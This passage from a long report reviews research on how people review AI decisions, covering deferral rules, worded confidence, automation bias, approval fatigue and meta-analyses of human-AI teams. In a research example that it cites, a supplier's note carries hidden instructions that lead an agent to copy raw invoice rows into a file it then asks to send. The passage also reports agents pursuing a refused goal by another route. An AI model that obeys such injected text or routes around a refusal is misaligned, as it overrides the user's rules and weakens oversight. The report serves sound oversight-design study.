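The closest match to a flagged case is one where both the person and the AI are unsure. In those cases, only the group that saw the AI's confidence together with its track record on high and low earners improved significantly. This group used the track record well. When its members were unsure and the AI confidently predicted a low income, for which its record was good, they switched to the AI's answer 89% of the time, compared with 60% in the group that saw confidence alone. When the AI confidently predicted a high income,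 for which its record was poor, they switched 41% of the time, compared with 57%. Each group had only a few dozen people, so showing the track record is a promising idea but not yet an established one.

The choice of track record also needs care. Papantonis and Belle displayed *recall*, which here is the share of actual low earners that the AI correctly identifies. A reviewer looking at a prediction of "low earner" needs to know how often that prediction is right, which can be very different. If low earners are rare, an AI can find nearly all of them and still be wrong in most of its "low earner" predictions.

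A fourth group also saw an explanation of which facts had most influenced the AI. Of these participants, 64.3% could later identify the most influential fact in a particular prediction, and nobody in the other groups could. But the fourth group was no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When these participants and the AI were both confident, their accuracy fell after they saw its output.

Explanations can do more harm when the reader lacks expertise. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which doctors and members of the public diagnosed skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, its answer lowered the public's accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with a written explanation. When the AI was right, the explained answer raised their accuracy by 13.4%. If these are percentage points, the test above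 implies that an explained answer would help such readers only if the AI were right in more than about 61% of cases. Doctors were harder to mislead. Adding an explanation didn't significantly change their accuracy, but it made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, found a clearer benefit from confidence figures. They asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 images. Participants were right on 36% before they saw the AI's suggestions. Afterwards, those who saw only a ranked list of suggestions were right on 52%, and those who also saw a probability for each were right on 57%. The probabilities didn't make them significantly more confident. But always accepting the AI's first suggestion would have scored 59%,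 so the probabilities may have helped mainly by persuading people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were.

That benefit is less useful for deferral, where the reviewer should get the cases they judge more accurately than the AI does. A message that makes them follow the AI more closely works against the purpose of deferring.

The exception is when the AI and the reviewer each have information the other lacks, as in the earlier example where the AI saw a patient's vital signs and the doctor heard the history. A request could then give the AI's evidence without its verdict. The doctor can combine "the vital signs rule out classes 3 and 4" with the patient's history, whereas "class 1, 50% confident" is mostly just an answer to agree with.

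### Putting doubt into words

Language models usually express doubt in sentences, and small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people in a simulated trivia task relied on 96% of answers that began with "I am certain it's" and 4% of those that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's", although few writers would think carefully before swapping one for the other. An office that lets a language model word its own requests may therefore be changing, without noticing, how much reviewers rely on it.

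Doubt has a weaker effect when people can look for evidence themselves. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Some also saw an AI's answers, half of which were right. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". Another group saw impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

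| What participants saw | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 63.9% | 80.9% |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 67.9% | 77.6% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 58.4% |

The last group never saw the AI's answers, so its agreement with them is coincidental. First-person doubt recovered nearly 9 of the 10 points that people lost by having the AI. Impersonal doubt had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

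The researchers added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the doubt gave no information about which answers were wrong. It seems to have helped by making people more cautious in general, which was bound to improve accuracy when the AI was wrong half the time. Within the first-person group, accuracy was almost the same on answers with doubt (75.7%) and without it (73.6%). With an AI that was right on 95% of questions, the same caution could easily have made people less accurate.

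People did best with no AI answer. One reason may be that the answer replaced their own research, since 93% of those without the AI said they had searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw its answers with no stated doubt. Failing to collect evidence is a different problem from anchoring, which makes a reviewer weigh evidence badly. Together with the wildlife experiment, this result makes a reasonable case for withholding the AI's guess from the reviewer, at least at first, when the AI is right on only about half of flagged cases.

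Frequent expressions of doubt can also make people less willing to use a system again. Participants who saw doubt expressed in the first person rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 for those who saw none. A developer who wants people to keep using a product may therefore have a reason to make it sound more certain than it should.

### Confidence that is too high or too low

Ideally, the wording would match the AI's actual chance of being right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how closely it does by asking people to estimate whether a language model's answers were correct. In one part of the study, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling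 which were correct.

The models' internal probabilities contained more information than their explanations conveyed. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher internal probability about 75–78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then had the models express low, medium or high confidence, and selected the judgements where the wording matched the internal probability. This narrowed the gap between people's estimates and the models' probabilities, but it didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. When people rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. They could better tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't know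 the right answer themselves, and a well-worded request can't make up for that lack of knowledge.

These were older models, including GPT-3.5, but newer work suggests that the underlying signal is still limited. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 70% and 85% on the same pairwise measure. In its example, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also discard more than half of its correct answers. So a model that honestly says "I'm not sure" will often be right, and reviewers who notice this may start to ignore the warning.

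An overconfident AI encourages *misuse*, where people follow wrong advice, and an underconfident one encourages *disuse*, where they reject correct advice. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that an underconfident AI led to more disuse, which reduced how much the AI improved accuracy. Erring towards underconfidence can therefore do harm, for example when someone rejects correct advice to treat a tumour.

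*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found in a randomised experiment that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's, and that the shift could persist after the AI was gone. For most users, this could make their self-confidence a worse match for their accuracy. Suppose a reviewer is right on 75% of flagged cases and knows it, but every request shows an AI confidence of about 55%. If the reviewer's self-confidence drifts down to 60%, they may ask colleagues for second opinions they don't need, or accept an AI guess they should overrule. The effect may be especially strong for reviewers who see only flagged cases, because every confidence figure they see is low.

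The same kind of shift can help when people's self-confidence is misplaced. In the plant and animal study, people who considered themselves knowledgeable were more confident but not consistently more accurate. When Subramanian and colleagues showed participants probabilities, this group's confidence fell, while that of people who considered themselves less knowledgeable rose. Since the two groups were about equally accurate, it made sense for their confidence to converge. With a real specialist and a novice, the same convergence would hide the specialist's advantage from both.

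### Why the AI is unsure

A confidence of 0.6 can have very different causes, and what the reviewer should do depends on the cause. A benefits office might encounter at least four of these causes.

| Source of doubt | Example | What the reviewer needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | The claimant's wage record is missing | Obtain the record, or decide whether the claim can go ahead without it |
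| Unfamiliar case | The training data contained no jobs like the claimant's | Apply the rules and their own experience afresh |
| Unclear instruction | The guidance says "recent work" without defining "recent" | Find out what the guidance means and have someone correct it |
| Contested value | The claimant resigned to care for a parent, and officials disagree about whether that is a good enough reason | Make a judgement within their authority and give reasons for it |

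Looking harder may not help when the data are poor. The deferral notice in the wildlife experiment may have worked because people looked harder, which helps when there is a gazelle on the horizon but not when the picture is too dark to show one. An officer who sees only "confidence 0.6" may spend twenty minutes rereading a file that can't settle the question, when knowing that a wage record was missing would have let them ring the employer.

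A confidence figure deserves least trust on unfamiliar cases, because nobody has been able to test the AI's calibration on them. In an extreme example from the plant and animal study, the AI's five suggestions didn't include the correct label for 5 of the 32 images, so the researchers added it at the bottom of the list with a probability below 1%. Participants who relied on the probabilities would have ruled out the right answer first. When a case is unfamiliar, telling the reviewer that it is "unlike anything in the training data" would be more useful than giving any percentage.

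When an instruction is unclear, the reviewer has to decide what it means, and needs to see the competing interpretations to do so. If the office defines "recent" as the past twelve months, that settles every claim that depended on the word. If the system instead sends each of these claims to a different officer as an ordinary low-confidence case, the officers may choose different definitions. The agents described earlier, which rate how much a user's instructions leave open, at least separate this kind of doubt from doubt about the facts.

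When a decision depends on a contested value, even the meaning of the confidence figure is unclear. If the AI learned from past decisions, "60% eligible" may mean only that about 60% of officers approved similar claims, which does not show which side was right. Presenting the figure as the AI's guess could pull the officer towards the majority view on a question the office has asked a person to judge. The request could instead set out the main considerations on each side and ask the officer to choose and explain.

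Getting the AI to identify the cause is harder than listing the possibilities. In one example, Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together, and it correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When a prompt instructed it to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reviewer could waste time on this false reason for doubting a correct answer or, worse, be convinced by it.

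Where possible, the stated reason should come from something the office can verify, such as an empty field in the file or a measured difference between the case and the training data. None of the experiments above compared requests that gave different reasons for doubt, so the argument for including reasons is still untested.

### What people infer from silence

When an AI flags some cases, people may draw conclusions about the rest. In the scan example, the AI was wrong on 6.7% of all scans but only 3% of the unflagged ones, so people had reason to trust its answer more when there was no flag. But they would be wrong to conclude that someone had checked the scan. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output or the absence of a warning without enough checking, makes that mistake easier.

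Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found a similar problem with news headlines. When they put warnings on some false headlines, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than they did when no headlines had warnings. A missing warning could mean that fact-checkers had approved the headline or that they had never looked at it. In a second study, about which headlines people would share, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

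The analogy with review requests holds only partly. Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of headlines, so a missing warning often means little. A deferring AI scores every case, so a missing flag is informative to the extent that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Readers also judge unmarked headlines for themselves, whereas no reviewer sees an unflagged case, so any false reassurance would affect people who come across the decision later, such as a doctor reading an old scan result or a claimant wondering whether to appeal.

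The AI in the headline studies is closer to an assistant that answers every question and expresses doubt about some. The experiment by Kim and colleagues allows a rough check of whether doubt about some answers makes the others more believable. If it does, people who saw doubt on some answers should have agreed with the remaining answers more often than people who never saw any doubt. The first-person group agreed with 79.5% of the answers that carried no doubt, slightly less than the 80.9% in the group that never saw any. In the impersonal group, the figure was 84.7%. The two differences point in opposite directions and the figures come from separate statistical models, so they neither establish an implied truth effect nor rule one out. At least one participant did reason that way, writing, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

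The absence of a notice may also have affected participants in the wildlife experiment. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, but participants didn't know this. Because some photographs had a notice, participants could have assumed that the AI had found the others easy. If they took less care over those, some of the notice's 3.5-point advantage came from lower accuracy on the photographs without one. A comparison group that never saw any notices would show how much.

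The verified headlines suggest labelling the unflagged cases too as a remedy. A scan result could be labelled "read by software, not checked by a doctor", with the error rate from a regular audit of unflagged scans. The office should avoid a green tick or the word "cleared", because either could suggest that someone had checked the scan.

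## Giving the reviewer the means to decide

Even a clear, well-reasoned request gives reviewers little control if they have forty seconds to answer it or can't say no. To decide a flagged case properly, reviewers need time, the relevant information, the skill to use it, the authority to reject every option, and few enough requests to give each one attention. An office can often tell from its own records when one of these is missing.

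| What is missing | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Time | Hard cases take no longer than easy ones |
| Information | Reviewers approve without opening the file, or hunt elsewhere for basic facts |
| Skill | Reviewers do no better on flagged cases than the AI's own guess |
| Authority | Reviewers record doubts about a case and approve it anyway |
| A manageable number of requests | Reviews get faster and refusals rarer as the day goes on |

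Several of these signs come from Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Each can have an innocent cause, since a quick approval may just mean an easy case, so Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff rather than help them.

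### The facts behind a request

When an agent asks for approval, the user often sees only the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where that isn't enough. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can see the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

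The researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
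| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer had to judge whether that broke the user's rule. Compared with the log, this screen lowered unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the plausible range was from a 20-point fall to a 4-point rise. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, and reading them took about twice as long. An office that adds a full log to each request without lowering its daily targets may therefore gain very little.

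Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, a much larger share than most users ever see, so people could well be less alert at work.

Some prompts don't show the consequences of approval at all. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an agent asks to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

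### Skill and the irony of automation

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an *irony of automation*. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared when the system needs help. Deferral can make this worse, because an officer who sees only flagged claims gets no practice on ordinary ones and may gradually lose a sense of what they look like.

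The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how badly a handover can go. The pilots who took over from the autopilot had no reliable speed readings either, and they had to work out what had failed while flying by hand. They had full authority over the aircraft but lacked time, clear information and enough preparation for that situation. By contrast, a benefits officer can put a confusing claim aside and ring a colleague.

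Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with AI agents also weakens the skills people need to oversee them. They cite research linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, and note that some developers have become distant from the code they must review. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the training will reward confident, oversimplified summaries. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, so it doesn't establish that the loop is already operating.

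One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one action in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but not to rule it out. Their main remedy for lost skill is regular practice without AI. This seems sensible, but nobody yet knows how much practice a reviewer of AI decisions needs.

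### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer's skill can also change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of the scans without cancer early in the morning, but 71.7% by late morning.

Mou and colleagues allow for this by letting the reviewer's chance of error depend on the time $t$ as well as the case $x$, which changes the earlier rule to

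$$\text{defer} \iff e_{\text{AI}}(x) > e_{\text{rev}}(x,t) + c(x)$$

(Their version leaves out the cost of review, $c$.) The AI hands over more cases when the reviewer is doing well and keeps more as the reviewer tires.

They tested this on an image-sorting task with simulated reviewers, whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people. The system was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than a standard one. Replaying the real people's answers gave similar gains, although each person gave only 200 answers and the smallest gain could have been chance. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of each person's accuracy. Withholding all feedback on their recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so a hospital where doctors' accuracy follows a stable daily pattern might not need to track each doctor's mistakes in real time.

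This remedy has two problems. A system that stops deferring to a tired reviewer gets no new answers from them, so it can't detect when they have recovered. It also decides more cases alone just when the reviewer is least able to notice its errors. Rest may be the better remedy. In the radiology study behind another of the simulations, doctors' performance partly recovered after a midday break.

### When one kind of case fills the queue

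Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that a reviewer's accuracy on one case can depend on the other cases in the queue, although deferral rules usually assume it doesn't.

They first tested whether three deferral methods defer too many cases of a rare class. In a set of chest X-rays, only 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. That is heavy over-selection, but if the condition is equally rare among new patients, only about 12 to 16 of every 100 deferred X-rays would show it.

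In other tasks, the queue became much more lopsided when the researchers reduced the number of training examples from one class. For galaxy photographs, that class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two methods, and from 46% to 67% under the third.

The researchers tested how a lopsided queue affects people by asking 226 participants to sort 150 deferred galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". A non-smooth galaxy has visible structure, such as spiral arms. Participants knew that an AI had passed the images to them, but they didn't know the proportion of each type and got no feedback.

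| Group | Participants | Smooth images | Non-smooth images | Accuracy on smooth images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 73 | 75 | 75 | 72% |
| Mostly smooth | 72 | 135 | 15 | 62% |
| Mostly non-smooth | 81 | 15 | 135 | 79% |

People were least accurate on each type of galaxy when that type made up most of the images. For smooth galaxies, the gap between 72% and 79% was not statistically significant. For non-smooth galaxies, the odds of a correct classification were 1.89 times as high in the balanced group as in the mostly non-smooth group, and higher still in the mostly smooth group.

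The groups didn't differ significantly when the analysis gave both classes equal weight, so the lopsided sets probably didn't make people worse at telling galaxies apart. Instead, they gave the rarer answer too often. Those in the mostly smooth group called about 51 of their 135 smooth galaxies non-smooth, although their set held only 15 non-smooth galaxies. Since most images belonged to the common class, these errors lowered total accuracy from 75% in the balanced group to about 65% in the other two.

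Pesenti and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the *test-taker's effect*. A student who has answered "B" five times in a row may start to doubt the next "B" because they expect the answers to be mixed. In the galaxy experiment, accuracy fell on the common class. This is the opposite of the *prevalence effect*, in which people searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage or a cancer on a mammogram, tend to miss it.

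As further evidence for the test-taker's effect, the researchers report that in the lopsided groups, a switch from one answer to the other was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. But this could happen without the effect. In the mostly smooth group, long runs would usually be runs of "smooth" and end with "non-smooth", which was usually a mistake in that group. Runs of "non-smooth" would be shorter and end with "smooth", which was usually right. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence for the drop in accuracy than for its cause.

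The researchers suggest warning reviewers that the deferred cases may be uneven, but they didn't test this. A warning could also cause errors, because a reviewer who learns that nine in ten cases are harmless might start to miss the tenth, as airport screeners do.

### Authority to reject every option

A reviewer with time, facts and skill still can't decide much if the system offers only poor choices, as in the last situation of the drone experiment, where every action ended in a crash. The form of the request affects which choices the reviewer has. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user approve, reject or edit an action before the agent takes it. Other products let the user attach comments to an approval. With either, a user could tell the agent to send the auditor only the totals,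 which a yes or no wouldn't allow.

Rejecting an action may not stop the agent from pursuing the same goal either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. That is useful if the user objected only to the method, but if they objected to the goal, the agent may pursue it again by a route that doesn't need permission. Users should therefore be able to say, when they refuse, whether they object to the method or the goal.

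In an office, a reviewer's authority to overrule the AI depends on managers as well as software. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the AI's output and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage careful review. A reviewer who has formal authority to overrule the AI but misses a target each time they use it will probably use it less often than they should.

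### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue* as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. An agent would be wrong to treat all those clicks as a sign of growing trust.

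*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that they approve without checking, since most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't simply approve everything.

Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue seems to have made things worse, but most testers approved the command even early in a session, so asking less often would probably not be enough on its own.

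Anthropic ran this study to support *auto mode*, in which software checks each action and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. The comparison also leaves out how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that missing 11% is still a serious gap, although he agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval.

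Many users have stopped answering approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that automatic approval had played a part in 80 of them.

This doesn't always mean that users have given up control. In Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupted the agent in more turns (about 9%, compared with 5%). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be partly right, since the most common reason for interrupting was to give missing context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026),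 a study of how developers work with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

### Fewer requests, better placed

The case for fewer requests is that reviewers have limited attention, so each unnecessary request makes them less likely to look properly at the next important one. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied where to put the checks in a long task. Seven of the eight people they interviewed disliked checking only at the end, because an early mistake could spoil everything after it. But one said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

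A simplified calculation shows why the best answer is usually in between. Suppose each step takes $s$ seconds and goes wrong with probability $p$, each check takes $k$ seconds, and a mistake spoils all the work up to the next check. If the user checks every $m$ steps, the checks cost $k/m$ seconds per step, and mistakes waste about $p \times \frac{m}{2} \times s$. The total is lowest when

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{ps}}$$

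If a step and a check each take 20 seconds and 2% of steps go wrong (these figures are invented), the user should check every ten steps. In a 30-step task, checks and wasted work would then take about 2 minutes, compared with over 3 minutes if the user checks only at the end and about 10 if they check every step. If the agent made a quarter as many mistakes, the user could check half as often.

Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed model and tested it with 48 people. Checks placed by the model shortened tasks by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The experiment didn't include a group that approved every step, so it is more direct evidence for adding checks in the middle of a task than for removing them. My calculation also assumes that the user notices every mistake at each check, which is far too optimistic for people like Anthropic's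 testers.

Developers can tie checks to risk instead of spacing them evenly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. In Anthropic's autonomy study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so a rule requiring approval only for those would produce very few requests. However, Claude made that estimate by looking at actions one at a time and could have missed harm that builds up over several steps. In the invoice example, the rule would at least require approval for the email to the auditor, but the user would still need to know where the attachment came from.

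Another option is a *sandbox*, an isolated area where the agent needs approval only to reach outside it. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Developers can also make actions easy to undo, so that the user doesn't have to catch every mistake beforehand. This works for edited files but not for sent emails.

Automated checking reduces interruptions. Cursor, which makes another programming agent, reports that only about 7% of chats in its auto-review mode interrupt the user even once. That figure measures only convenience, since a checker that approved everything would lower it further.

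Claude Code's users often reject plans, so asking about whole plans may be the most promising way to use the reviewer's remaining attention. A plan shows what the agent intends before it has done much work, and the user can judge it against their own goal. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. In the invoice example, the plan could have been acceptable, because the agent departed from it only after reading the supplier's note.

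## Testing whether the joint decisions are better

Time, information and training for reviewers all cost money, so an office needs to know whether they lead to better decisions. The easiest test compares people who have the AI's help with people who don't, but it doesn't show whether the AI would do better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people looked for fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's predictions, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so involving people made the results worse.

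The same experimenters ran a bird-identification task with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Only the bird result shows *complementarity*, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Comparing the joint score with that of people alone is still useful when the law or ethics rules out leaving a decision to software.

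### What a fair test compares

For a deferral system, the test has two parts. Let $f$ be the share of cases that the AI flags, $a$ its error rate on unflagged cases, and $r$ the reviewer's error rate on flagged ones. The share of all cases that the two of them get wrong is

$$J = (1-f)\,a + f\,r$$

Deferral leads to fewer errors than the AI alone whenever the reviewer makes fewer errors than the AI on the flagged cases, since the errors on unflagged cases are the same either way. To improve on the reviewer alone, the AI must make fewer errors than the reviewer would on the unflagged cases. An office that studies only its flagged cases can therefore fail to notice that deferral is producing more errors than the reviewer would alone. If the AI in the thousand-scan example were right on 90% of the unflagged scans instead of 97%, the results on flagged scans would not change, but there would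 be 115 errors in total, more than the 97 that the reviewer would make alone.

This reasoning assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on a hard case whether it arrives in the ordinary mix or in a queue of flagged cases. That may not hold, because the mix of images changed people's accuracy in the galaxy experiment, and Bondi and colleagues found that even a short message changed it. Reviewers in a test should therefore know that they are part of the system, and should work with its real queue, messages and time limits.

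An office could run such a test by randomly assigning some cases to the reviewer alone and others to the deferral system for a few months. To measure how the AI would do alone, the office can record its answer to every case and check those answers later, without letting it decide every case. This works because a classifier gives the same answer whether or not anyone acts on it, which may not be true of a person.

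The office should also decide beforehand how much each kind of error matters. A hospital could reduce its total errors by recalling fewer healthy women while missing more tumours. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that reviewers may be worth including even when the AI is more accurate on average, if they catch rare but extremely damaging errors.

### What experiments have found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, a difference measured in standard deviations, so that they could compare tasks scored in different ways. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

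| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve choosing an answer | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

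On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. The figure for creative tasks is based on only 34 results, though the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant.

The relative ability of the person and the AI made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at knowing when to trust it. The bird and hotel review examples fit this explanation. A person who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding when an AI is wrong about one.

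These results mostly concern advice. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average effect of +0.22 was so uncertain that the true value could easily be negative. One of them, by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), tested deferral. The AI classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected the person to be, and passed the rest to the person. Together they were right on 84% of images, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

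In that experiment, people were weaker than the AI, yet the combination did better than the AI alone, which is the reverse of the usual pattern for advice. This is probably because the software chose whose answer to use, so people didn't have to judge when to overrule it. One experiment can't show how often this works, but it suggests that offices shouldn't apply the −0.54 figure to deferral.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers by 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments but stays clearly negative. It rests on just 171 results, because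 fewer than one in ten came from an experiment that measured the AI alone. Most of this research therefore can't show whether people with AI did better than the AI alone.

Experiments that divided the work between people and AI tended to have better results. The researchers treat this as a finding to investigate further, since those experiments may have differed in other ways and the analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. They also checked the AI agents on only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies and agree on the main result, so an office should expect that merely showing people an AI's answer won't lead to better decisions than the person or the AI, whichever is better, would make alone. How far a particular office will fall short is much harder to predict, because results varied widely in both analyses.

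### When two judges beat the better one

Psychologists have studied the same problem in pairs of people. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes an experiment, published by Bahador Bahrami and colleagues in 2010, in which each partner saw two displays of six striped patches and had to say which display contained a patch with slightly different contrast. If the partners disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. The joint decisions were significantly better than the better partner's individual decisions.

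Their model explains this through shared confidence. Suppose the true difference in contrast is $\Delta$, and each partner's impression of it is $x$, blurred by noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A partner's *sensitivity* is $s = 1/\sigma$, so someone with less noise can detect smaller differences. Each partner tells the other how strong the impression is relative to their own noise, $x/\sigma$, and the pair chooses whichever answer the sum favours. That sum has an average of $\Delta(s_1+s_2)$ and, if the partners' noise is independent, a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

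$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two equally good partners become about 41% more sensitive by working together. If partner 1 is the stronger, the pair beats that partner only when

$$s_2 > (\sqrt{2}-1)\,s_1 \approx 0.41\,s_1$$

If the stronger partner gets a display right 84% of the time, adding a partner who is right 79% of the time would give the pair an accuracy of 90%. Adding one who is right 62% of the time would give the pair 82%, which is worse than the stronger partner alone. The weaker partner must be right about 66% of the time for the pair to match the stronger partner.

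A weak partner lowers the pair's accuracy because both partners' confidence gets equal weight. If each could state a calibrated probability, a "70%" from the weaker partner would be as reliable as a "70%" from the stronger. The pair could then combine those probabilities correctly and reach a sensitivity of $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, which is never below the better partner's. So good calibration could remove the 41% limit.

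Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the partners' noise has a correlation of $\rho$, the $\sqrt{2}$ becomes $\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}$. At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker partner needs more than about 73% of the stronger partner's sensitivity for the pair to do better than the stronger partner alone. This matters for AI because people and software can find the same cases hard, as they did with the wildlife photographs.

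The evidence for this model comes from pairs of people, so the 41% figure is at best a rough guide for a person and an AI. Human partners also adjust to each other in ways that software may not. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* reports that the same statement of confidence can mean different things from different people, yet people still cooperate. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* notes that partners' confidence ratings tend to converge over repeated trials. An AI usually won't learn what its reviewer means by "fairly sure", even if the reviewer learns how often the AI is right when it gives a confidence of 0.6.

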